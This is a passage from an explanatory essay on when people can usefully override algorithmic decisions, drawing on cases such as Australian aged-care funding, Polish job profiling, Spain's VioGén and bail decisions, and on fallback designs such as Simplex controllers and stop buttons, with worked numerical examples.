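By early June the department had finalised 606 of these requests, leaving 383 people waiting. It had changed the decision in 132 cases, or 22 percent, but 215 people had withdrawn and 102 requests had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59 percent. The published outcomes don't account for the other 65 cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal and persist, so the 59 percent can't be taken as the error rate for all funding decisions.

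It is also unclear what a successful review corrects. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules as everyone else, so they can probably help most when an assessor recorded something wrongly. The man whose daughter is moving away might appeal and still get level 3.

Most people never appeal. Suppose an algorithm sets the level of care too low for 500 of 10,000 people. If assessors notice 300 of these cases and may correct them, 200 people are left with too little care. If the only remedy is an appeal, and 50 of the 500 appeal and 30 succeed, 470 are left with too little. The override looks much better in this example, but the example assumes that assessors don't spoil many correct results, which depends on how well they use the power.

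Delay harms even those who win. One funding level is worth A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, so a six-month wait means A$2,650 to A$10,000 of missed care. Paying the money later can't provide the showers and meals that someone went without. Queues lengthen the delay. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. Despite her considerable needs, she faced a wait of ten to eleven months, during which her condition could become much worse.

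Appeals are also a slow way to find faults in the rules. Each successful appeal corrects one case and leaves the rule unchanged. The department could look for a common cause among the 132 changed decisions and correct the rule for everyone, including those who never complained. The Ombudsman criticised the department for making too little use of complaints in this way. Overrides with written reasons would give the department the same information sooner, because assessors would record each problem the day they found it.

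## What people do when they are allowed to override

Australia's aged care assessors can no longer override the algorithm, and whether they should regain that power depends partly on how well they would use it. Officials elsewhere already have it, as do many judges, doctors and retail managers. Their overrides are fairly easy to count but much harder to evaluate, because that requires knowing what the correct decision would have been.

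### Officials who rarely disagree

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The program proposed a profile based on 24 pieces of information, most of which a clerk collected in an interview by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The clerk could accept the proposed profile, or choose another and give a reason.

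Early statistics showed that clerks in Polish job centres overrode the profiling tool's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Later research put the figure higher, but still below 4 percent. Yet in a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed.

The override rate also does not count some of what the clerks did. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. Clerks could adjust a profile without rejecting a result by choosing answers that led to the profile they had in mind. Australian assessors could slant their answers in the same way.

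Nobody can say how many of the Polish overrides were right, because there was no correct profile to compare the clerks' choices with. The ministry had set the formula's points to put about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and 20 percent in each of the other two, not to predict who would find work. It later changed the target to 70 and 15 percent. A clerk who rejected a profile was partly disputing how the ministry had divided its budget.

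Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. It relies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether he used a weapon. Women with higher scores get more protection, including regular patrols near their homes. The police train officers to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, but officers accept about 95 percent of scores, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

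The Star reports that VioGén had rated 55 of 98 women as at negligible or low risk before their current or former partners killed them. This doesn't show that officers should have overridden more scores. About 85 percent of active cases were in those two groups in November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the share was similar when police assessed the 98 women, the 15 percent of cases with higher scores led to 44 percent of the deaths, and a woman with a higher score was more than four times as likely to be killed, even with the extra protection.

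The scores therefore seem to be informative, and officers who changed them at random would probably do harm. But 14 percent of the women rated low risk reported being harmed again. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the 5 percent of scores that officers changed were the right ones to change. The women might have helped to identify mistakes, but Eticas found that only 35 percent knew their score.

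### Screeners, judges and merchants

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a program that scores each family's risk from official records. For a time, a software fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, and the screeners saw wrong scores without being told. This let researchers study how people respond to such errors.

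De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were using the tool, since their decisions moved closer to the scores after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

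This is good evidence that people can resist a faulty algorithm, though it comes from one county, where many screeners had learned the job without the tool. The researchers also compared the decisions with corrected scores, which aren't the same as what later happened to the children.

Judges did less well in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's (2023) study of bail decisions in a large US city, where an algorithm recommended whether to release defendants before trial. As in most such research, the data showed whether released defendants committed an offence or missed a hearing, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang could therefore use the lenient judges' results to help estimate what would have happened if the strict judges had released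 the people they detained.

Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and many of their overrides were no better than random choices. A minority did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events. Barring all judges from overriding the algorithm would prevent these good overrides too, but a court can't easily tell in advance which judges will make them.

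Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where a program recommended which products to stock. They compared profits when merchants could and couldn't override the program. Overrides lowered profits overall but raised them on newer products whose sales were still growing, for which the program had little sales history. The losses came from older products, for which the program had plenty of data and the merchants had less to add.

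In all of these cases, people improved on the program mainly when they had relevant information that the program lacked. This suggests that an override deserves more trust when the person can name the missing fact, as when the Australian assessor knows that a man's daughter is moving away.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers in field studies can seldom tell which advice was wrong, so experimenters introduce errors deliberately. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

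In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, doctors who had received AI training diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers planted errors in some of the suggestions shown to one group, and that group's diagnoses were less accurate than those of the group given sound suggestions. The training therefore didn't fully protect doctors from the errors. Because both groups had AI help, the trial didn't test whether doctors given faulty suggestions would have done better with none.

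The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger experiment the same year, with people who work in hiring and lending in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated against certain applicants, and others from one designed to be fair. The participants followed both about equally often. They may have had little chance to notice the discrimination, because someone judging one application at a time can't see a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

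People also ignore good advice, as the Citigroup trader did when he dismissed warnings about his order. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review of clinical studies that found practitioners used decision support on average in only 34.2 percent of the cases where they could have. Meyer also reports that studies find fairly consistently that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. Less knowledgeable users can do worse with an aid than the aid would do by itself, while experts gain little from it.

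### How a careful reviewer can add errors

A reviewer who catches most of an algorithm's mistakes can still make its decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm gets 2 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer catches 60 percent of these errors and corrects them properly, but she also wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct decisions:

| | Algorithm was right | Algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|
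| Reviewer accepts the decision | 9,310 | 80 |
| Reviewer changes the decision | 490 | 120 |

She makes 610 changes, of which 120, or about one in five, are right. Errors rise from 200 to 570 (80 she misses and 490 she introduces), or from 2 percent to 5.7 percent. There are 49 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistaken changes outweighs a good rate of catching errors.

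Overrides reduce the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Here e is the algorithm's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. Training her to catch more errors can't be enough in this example, because even if she caught all 200, her 490 mistaken changes would remain. She has to leave correct decisions alone more often. If w falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, she wrongly changes 98 correct decisions and fixes 120 errors, and total errors drop to 178. Her overrides neither add nor remove errors overall when w is about 1.2 percent.

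At her original rates, she would reduce total errors if the algorithm were worse, wrong more than about 7.7 percent of the time. This may be why the merchants did well with new products. An organisation can create similar conditions by sending her only the doubtful cases. Suppose the algorithm can pick out 1,000 decisions that contain 100 of its 200 errors. She then corrects 60 of the 100 wrong decisions and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so total errors fall from 200 to 185. This works only if the algorithm can identify its doubtful decisions, which the Allegheny program evidently couldn't.

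Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. The reviewer is worth having even at her original rates if an uncorrected error does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken change (490 ÷ 120). Leaving a violent man's victim without protection is surely worse than sending a patrol to a street that doesn't need it. A police force could therefore reasonably accept many mistaken changes that raise a woman's risk level, but few that lower it.

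### Why people go along with the machine

Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency, in which people stop checking because a system has usually been right. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and it gets worse when other work competes for their attention. It weakens when the system fails often. This makes the base-rate problem harder, because when a supplier improves an algorithm, the reviewer has fewer errors to find and will probably find a smaller share of them.

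The Polish clerks also had more practical reasons. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish caseworkers, argues that earlier research paid too much attention to cognitive limits. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how staff supervise an algorithm.

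Time targets can discourage overrides even if no manager intends them to. Suppose a clerk has 15 minutes per person and sees 24 people in a six-hour day. Accepting a profile takes a few seconds, but explaining a refusal takes 10 minutes. If she refuses three profiles, she loses half an hour and sees only 22 people. A manager who counts only the people seen will consider her slower than a colleague who accepts every profile.

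Extra work had a similar effect in a large online experiment in 2025, in which people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, who tended to trust it too much.

Blame can keep even a confident official from acting. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the program is wrong, so overriding is the better decision. If she wrongly accepts its output, she can share the blame with the program, which costs her 1 unit of trouble. If she wrongly overrides it, she bears the blame alone, which costs her 5:

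expected trouble from accepting = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

expected trouble from overriding = 0.4 × 5 = 2

She accepts unless she is more than 83 percent sure that the program is wrong. The EDPS likewise notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will turn out to have been right.

Managers can change these incentives by holding staff responsible for the quality of their decisions, whether or not they followed the machine. In a laboratory experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Later reviewers of the research called the evidence inconclusive, and accountability could also encourage people to override too much. Adding a second person to check decisions may help less than managers expect, since people tend to put in less effort when they share a monitoring task.

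### Losing the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may become worse at correcting a machine the longer they work with it. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, who therefore keep the hardest cases. People also have to watch the machine, but when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. When the machine fails, they have to take over a job they no longer practise.

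Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 disturbances a year and its operators deal with all of them. A new controller takes over the 950 easiest. Five teams of operators share the other 50, so each team handles about ten a year. The operators had learned how the plant behaves by dealing with the easy disturbances, and without that practice they are less ready for the hard ones.

The plant's operators may handle manual operation well at first, because they learned the job before the controller was installed. Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators won't have this experience. A company that tests manual operation in the first year could therefore get a good result that no longer holds once those operators retire.

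Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, nobody can reliably check those decisions in real time, even with practice. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and may reject a good one because it looks odd.

Studies of pilots suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they had practised little. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who actively followed the flight while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better.

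Manual flying skills can also decline. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely by hand in a simulator than short-haul pilots. In a control room, losing mental skills is more worrying, because an operator's main job after a failure is to work out what is happening.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths on the video during colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients.

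The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers didn't assign the examinations at random, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well.

The result is also hard to apply to control rooms. The doctors still performed colonoscopies regularly, some with AI and some without, whereas a grid operator may go for years without disconnecting a city. That could make the operator's loss of skill much worse. Spotting a growth on a video is also a different task from diagnosing a fault with colleagues, and the two skills may fade at different speeds. The study supports Bainbridge's general concern, but an electricity company can't use it to work out how often its staff need practice drills.

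### Whether rules on oversight make things better

Many laws and policies require a person to supervise an algorithm's decisions. Green (2022) argues that people mostly can't do what these rules expect of them, and that the rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable. A government agency can buy a poor tool, have a clerk approve its results and blame the clerk when something goes wrong. The agency and the company that sold the tool then escape responsibility.

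Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic review approved this justification.

Such a review might have stopped the Polish system. The ministry would have had to defend dividing people by quota and show that clerks could correct wrong profiles in the time they had. Instead, it kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to them in court.

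One reply, argued in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, is to keep human oversight but assess continuously and rigorously whether it works, since untested oversight could leave people worse off. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, except that the testing would happen while the system is in use.

A stronger objection to Green's proposal, based on the Allegheny study, is that a review before adoption can't catch a fault that appears only once the system is running. In Allegheny, the screeners gave children some protection from wrong scores before anyone corrected the software. Green's proposal allows human oversight where evidence supports it, so an agency could keep such screeners and would be wrong to read the argument as a reason to remove them.

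A group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists in New Zealand has proposed a different condition, which concerns the algorithm itself. They argue that in high-stakes work, an organisation generally shouldn't rely on an algorithm unless it is significantly better than human experts at the task. The danger is greatest when a tool is good enough for people to stop checking it but still makes serious mistakes. People stay alert to a tool that often fails, and they rarely need to correct one that is nearly perfect. The group allows exceptions for weaker tools that add information people don't have, but urges great caution with them.

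When no algorithm is good enough for a whole job, one proposal is to use an algorithm only for the parts it does extremely well. The example given is New Zealand's accident insurer, which planned in 2018 to let a program approve simple claims and leave all other decisions, including every refusal, to staff. The insurer accepts about 96 percent of claims, so the program could take over much of the work. Its mistakes would cost the insurer money but would not deny anyone treatment.

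This division of work is attractive because it doesn't ask staff to watch a screen for rare errors. The general condition is harder to apply. The insurer can compare its program with millions of past claims, but no such comparison was possible for the Polish profiles, and researchers studying bail needed years of data and an unusual method to make one. The condition can also lead to more mistakes. If officials get 10 percent of 10,000 cases wrong and a program gets 9 percent wrong, the program isn't significantly better, but rejecting it means 100 more mistakes. The group could answer that staff would soon stop checking the program, which is a real risk if it makes rare but very serious mistakes.

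Even an algorithm that is far better than people can stop working. T2 settles payments much faster and more accurately than clerks could, and no reviewer would improve its results by changing individual payments. But when its storage failed in February 2025, people had to keep the most urgent payments moving without it.

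## Designing stops, fallbacks and manual modes

Urgent payments kept moving during T2's outage because emergency arrangements were already in place. Engineers and managers often decide years before a failure what a stop button stops, who may press it, what takes over and how the system starts again.

### Stopping and pausing

An emergency stop ends an automated process, and someone must then restart it, often through a long procedure. An intervention changes the process only for a set time or a single case, while the system stays active in the background and then resumes. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the difference with the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins the motorway just in front of a truck, the assistant may brake unnecessarily. Some drivers therefore switch it off near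 junctions and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and alerts the driver that it has done so.

People tend to avoid a stop that is costly to restart, and let a doubtful process run on. Often this is a reasonable choice. Suppose a fault would cost a factory €100,000, and stopping costs €50,000 because the restart takes a day. Stopping is worthwhile only if:

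chance of a real fault > cost of stopping ÷ cost of the fault = 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 50 percent

If the operator can instead pause the machine for €2,000, she should act at a 2 percent chance, so a cheap pause lets her intervene on suspicion alone.

Herrmann also wants a record of every intervention, because a driver who presses the button at every junction has found a problem that engineers should fix permanently. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so there is little evidence of how well one would work.

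An automatic return makes sense when the system is sound and only the situation is unusual, as with the truck. If the program is faulty, the timer restarts it with the fault still there. A trading firm that halts a runaway program should therefore keep it off until a person turns it back on. Designers need to provide both kinds of pause and let operators see at a glance which one they have chosen.

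### Two controllers and a switch

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The capable controller runs the system, but control switches automatically to the simple one if the system nears a state from which the simple controller could not recover it.

The computer scientist Lui Sha, who helped develop the idea, calls it "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses methods from the older Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits the secondary one can handle.

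The water company could protect its tank in the same way. Its scheduling program would be the capable controller, and the simple controller would only close the inlet valve. A monitor would read the water level every minute and select the controller accordingly.

The threshold has to allow for the time that the simple controller needs. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, some safe states aren't recoverable, because physical systems have inertia. Suppose the tank overflows at 5 metres and fills by up to 0.25 metres a minute. The valve takes 2 minutes to close, up to a minute can pass between readings, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.05 metres:

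5.00 − 0.25 × (2 + 1) − 0.05 = 4.20 metres

If the engineer sets the threshold at 4.75 metres, the tank may overflow even if the monitor and the valve work perfectly, because the water can rise another half a metre while the valve closes. If she sets it at 3 metres to be safe, the program loses the use of much of the tank and can store less water when electricity is cheap.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid such overcautious thresholds. It works out the recoverable region for current conditions and can choose among several simple controllers. At the water company, the threshold could rise when the town is using a lot of water, since the tank then fills more slowly. In tests on a wheeled robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and about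 4 milliseconds at worst.

The switch can come very late if the fallback is fast enough. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, simulated a small grid whose solar panels had to keep their voltage within 3 percent of 480 volts. A neural network regulated the voltage, with a conventional controller as the fallback. To test the switch, they replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback about 9 milliseconds, or three time steps, before the voltage would have passed the limit. The grid performs less well on the fallback, which took 42 to 52 percent longer than the network to bring the voltage to its target. The proof that the system stays safe assumes that the equations accurately describe the real equipment.

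Returning control to the program requires a separate threshold. If the water company's program regained control at 4.19 metres, it might refill the tank at once, and the valve would open and close all night. Damare and colleagues let the network resume control only when another switch is unlikely within a set number of steps. For the tank, waiting until the level falls to 3.20 metres guarantees at least four minutes before the next switch. Returning control by mistake wears out the valve but doesn't flood the station, because the monitor will switch again in time.

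All this fails if the monitor shares the program's fault. When the sensor sticks at half full, a monitor that reads the same sensor also finds the tank half full and never switches. Suppose the program would overfill the tank once a year, and a monitor with its own sensor misses one such fault in 100. The tank then overflows once a century. If the monitor uses the program's sensor, and that sensor causes a tenth of the faults, the monitor misses all of those:

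0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 overflows a year, or one about every nine years

The complex and simple controllers can also share software, such as the operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the simple controller. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

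The simple controller often just halts the machine, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). That suits a delivery robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling them level and pulling up. A payment system would likewise need a fallback that still pays people.

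A related design corrects individual commands and leaves the capable controller in charge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a shield that simulates the next step for each action a learned controller proposes, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This loses less performance than a full switch, but a one-step simulation can miss harm that takes longer to appear.

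*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a Simplex layer to vehicles and robots that use large AI models, and keeping those models from controlling the equipment directly. The approach only works if someone can define the unsafe states precisely. Engineers can do that for a water level or a voltage, but nobody can define so precisely whether an older person is getting enough care.

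Plans fall in between, because a program can often check a plan much more easily than it can make one. In Sha's sorting example, a fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple one checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. An airline could check that every flight has a legal crew and, if not, fall back on a small timetable prepared in advance. The check needs accurate data, so it wouldn't have helped Southwest once the crew records were out of date.

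### The Right-to-Override proposal

Engineers usually decide what counts as unsafe, but a city's systems can also harm people by treating them unequally. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a way for residents and public bodies to interrupt the programs that run electricity supply, heating in public buildings and traffic signals. Any resident could ask for an override, and three levels of authority could order one:

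| Level | Who decides | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| 2 | Designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service quality passes a threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | Standing board with community members | Serious, lasting or systemic harm | 30 days |

The time limits keep an emergency decision from becoming permanent, but repairs can take longer than the limits allow. NATS needed nearly six hours to restore automatic processing in August 2023. Under a four-hour limit, an engineer in that position would have to get a higher authority to extend the stop or go back to relying on a program that was still broken.

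The proposal measures unfairness with a disparity ratio:

D = (harm to a group ÷ its normal use) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their normal use)

If people who depend on medical equipment lose 10 percent of their electricity in a power shortage and everyone else loses 5 percent, the ratio of the two losses, D, is 2. The suggested threshold for D is 1.2. Other thresholds cover the risk of an accident, the quality of service, and accessibility, where the limit is 30 minutes of lost access in a day.

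At each step, the software determines the program's proposed action and compares these measures with their thresholds. If all are within bounds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software selects a level, records the evidence, notifies the people concerned, switches to a fallback engineers have already validated, starts the timer and opens a review.

Mushkani tested this in three simulations. In the first, a grid had to cut 76.51 megawatt-hours of supply over a day. The original program cut 49.72 of these from customers with medical or accessibility needs, and the disparity was 5.61. With the override rule, these customers lost 14.22 megawatt-hours and the disparity fell to 0.69. The total cut was the same, so other customers' losses more than doubled, from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours.

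For the other customers, a ratio of 0.69 is a disparity of 1.45 (1 ÷ 0.69), which is above the threshold, so they could ask for their own override. Favouring people who need medical equipment is probably right, but the formula can't show that, so somebody has to decide which groups it protects.

In the second simulation, a heating program turned down the heat in a community centre at eight in the evening, although older visitors stayed until ten. An override kept them warm and used 77 more kilowatt-hours, about 1 percent of the building's energy use. In the third, a traffic program made pedestrians wait a median of 90.4 seconds. The override rule cut the median wait to 55.9 seconds but raised the average vehicle delay from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. Buses also ran more regularly. On average, pedestrians gained about 48 seconds and vehicles lost 6, so the change saves time overall if there is at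 least one pedestrian for every eight people in vehicles.

These results show how the rule would work but can't predict what it would do in a real city. All the data were synthetic and the thresholds illustrative, and the organisations that advised on the project didn't endorse any of the numbers. The original grid program's cost formula also put the protected customers at a disadvantage, which left plenty of room for improvement.

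Mushkani also offers a proof that if the fallback keeps the ratio below the cap at every step, the ratio for the whole period stays below it too. This doesn't hold when groups use electricity at different times. Suppose the protected customers need 20 megawatt-hours in the first hour and 10 in the second, while the others need 40 and then 80. Everyone loses 10 percent in the first hour and nothing in the second. The treatment is equal in both hours, but the protected customers lose 2 of 30 megawatt-hours and the others 4 of 120:

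(2 ÷ 30) ÷ (4 ÷ 120) = 2

The remedy is simple, which is to monitor the running total as well.

### Independent channels and stored data

An operator needs a source of information and a way to give orders that don't depend on the failing system. A second screen adds little if both screens use the same network. Designers can check for shared dependencies by listing the sensors, power supply, network, software and supplier behind the main system and its backup. If anything on both lists fails, it can disable both systems.

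Suppliers are easy to overlook. In 2022, the Danish railway DSB had to stop trains after attackers compromised a supplier, Supeo, whose application the drivers relied on. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an outage can halt a railway even if nobody has broken into its own network, and recommends that railways prepare backup communications, local control and restricted train movements. It adds that staff can't tell an attack from an equipment fault by network alarms alone, so they need independent evidence.

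Stored data can keep a service running only while it remains accurate. NATS held four hours of flight data but found that it stayed accurate for about two. Data lasts much longer where little changes. Suppose a benefits office pays 200,000 people a month, and the circumstances of 3 percent of them change. If its software fails, the office can repeat last month's payments and get 194,000 of them right. Correcting the other 6,000 is far better than paying nobody. This works only if the office keeps a copy of the payment list that staff can open without the failed software.

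### Permission in advance, and enough people

Managers can save time by deciding beforehand when staff should act. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) describe an arrangement in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and AI operates only within them. Both accept fully automatic action where people physically cannot react fast enough, as long as the system has safeguards. Circuit breakers and automatic load shedding already work this way.

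People can follow preset triggers too, such as a time limit for moving to a backup site. The written instruction should name a manager and a deputy, and state that nobody will blame them if the move turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise they may still wait to reach a director. Triggers also go out of date, as the Spanish load-shedding relays did when rooftop solar spread, so each should have a review date.

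A manual mode needs more staff than there are seats in the control room. A water company that needs two engineers at the controls day and night has 336 hours to cover each week, which takes ten engineers working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. With only six, it can run the pumps by hand for a few days on overtime, but not for a month. It could borrow engineers from a neighbouring company, unless both use the same software and lose it on the same day. Managers also have to limit demand to what the available staff can handle, or a backlog builds up.

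### Handing control back

People under pressure want to return to automatic control as soon as the system restarts. After a cyberattack, Athar and colleagues say, a railway must first confirm that it can trust its software, settings, passwords and data, and check the physical state of the line. The railway also needs some of these checks after a simpler failure, because trains and crews may have moved while the computer was off.

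Operators can then let the program make suggestions without carrying them out, and compare them with what staff are doing. If the two agree, the program can take over one district or a tenth of the payments, and later the rest. Staff should keep running the manual mode until the program has taken over everything. Releasing the whole backlog at once could overload the system again, as AWS found when its servers all tried to reconnect.

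### False stops and idle capacity

Even a very reliable monitor causes false stops if it checks often enough. Suppose the water company's monitor wrongly stops the pumps once in a million checks. At one check a minute, that is about one false stop every two years. A company with 500 pumping stations would have about five false stops a week, and its staff might start disabling the monitors.

Using three sensors can reduce this problem if the system stops only when at least two detect a fault. If each sensor independently misses one real fault in 100, at least two will miss the same fault only about once in 3,400 faults. False stops also become extremely rare, because two sensors would have to give a false alarm in the same minute. But sensors from the same batch may fail together, which would remove most of the improvement.

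Fallbacks cost money even when nobody needs them, just as slack in a crew schedule does. The water company can recover some of the cost by giving its ten engineers maintenance work on ordinary days. It must be able to call them back quickly, so work at the far end of the county is a poor choice.

### When the override channel is the weak point

A control that lets an operator stop a system may also let an attacker stop it. In August 2023, attackers halted trains in Poland by transmitting the railway's radio-stop command, a safety feature that did not verify the sender. The trains stopped safely, but the attack disrupted the railway. Athar and colleagues call the case central because the attackers needed neither sophisticated malware nor access to the railway's office computers.

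Authentication would have made this harder, but it can add delay and complexity to a command that has to work in an emergency. It also can't prevent every such attack. If trains stop when they lose their radio signal, anyone who can jam the radio can stop them without sending a command.

If 40 operators can each stop a system, and each does so by accident once in 20 years, the system has two accidental stops a year. Requiring a second person to confirm would prevent most of them but delay each stop by perhaps 30 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a payment system but not for a runaway trading program, which one person should be able to stop.

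Commands that change how a system operates need stricter protection than commands that pause it. An attacker who can pause the water company's pumps has a limited effect while the tank still holds water, but one who can raise the setting for the tank's maximum level can flood the station. A stop button should therefore give no access to the settings.

People may also use an override legitimately but for their own benefit, a risk that Mushkani raises. A district that wants to avoid power cuts could keep asking for overrides that move the cuts to other districts. Public records of each request would help people spot this, and a measure that includes the harm to other districts would make the requests harder to justify.

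### Matching the design to the obstacle

| Obstacle | Suitable design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Harm builds faster than people can react | Automatic limits, or a simple controller that takes over | False stops |
| Stopping does harm | A narrow pause, a fallback for urgent work, a preset time for moving to the backup | Idle capacity |
| Operators can't see the fault | Separate sensors, alarms and telephones | Duplicate equipment, which may still share a supplier |
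| People can handle only part of the demand | Limits on demand, stored data, staff on call | Delays for customers |
| The plan is too complex to redo | A small plan prepared in advance, and a program that checks plans | Less service during recovery |
| Officials lack authority | Levels of authority with time limits and written reasons | Inconsistent or self-interested overrides |
| People hesitate to act | Cheap pauses and triggers agreed in advance | Unnecessary pauses, outdated triggers |

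Many organisations face several of these obstacles at once, and the remedies can conflict. A bank hit by fraud may lose money faster than its staff can react, so it needs an automatic stop. But stopping all payments would leave people without wages. The bank can instead hold only payments that look suspicious, such as large ones to new recipients, while wages still go to the accounts that received them last month. That rule would miss a thief who makes many small payments, so the bank also needs a limit on the total going to new recipients.

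## How to show that an override will work

The water company's monitor closes the inlet valve when the tank gets too full, and an engineer can close it by hand if the monitor fails. Before the company relies on her, it should find out how often she would succeed. Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, because many of them count on an operator to hear an alarm and shut something down.

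### How much credit a person gets

Safety engineers give a safeguard credit by lowering their estimate of the risk. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a common method in the chemical industry, they multiply the yearly number of dangerous faults by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the pump program would overfill the tank once a year, the monitor misses one such fault in 100, and the engineer fails to stop one in ten of those that reach her:

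1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 floods a year

That is one flood in 1,000 years. If she fails half the time, the station floods five times as often:

1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 floods a year

The company can't learn from experience which figure is right, because the monitor lets a fault through only about once in a century.

The multiplication also assumes that the monitor and the engineer fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the monitor's failures come from a broken sensor that also feeds the engineer's screen, so that she never notices those faults:

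0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0019 floods a year

This nearly doubles the risk, even though she is as good as before at stopping the faults she can see. Athar and colleagues warn that a compromised supplier, password or update can make railway functions that appear independent fail together. *LOPA*, a symposium paper on the method, says the analysis can give people a false sense of security because they wrongly conclude that it has demonstrated enough risk reduction.

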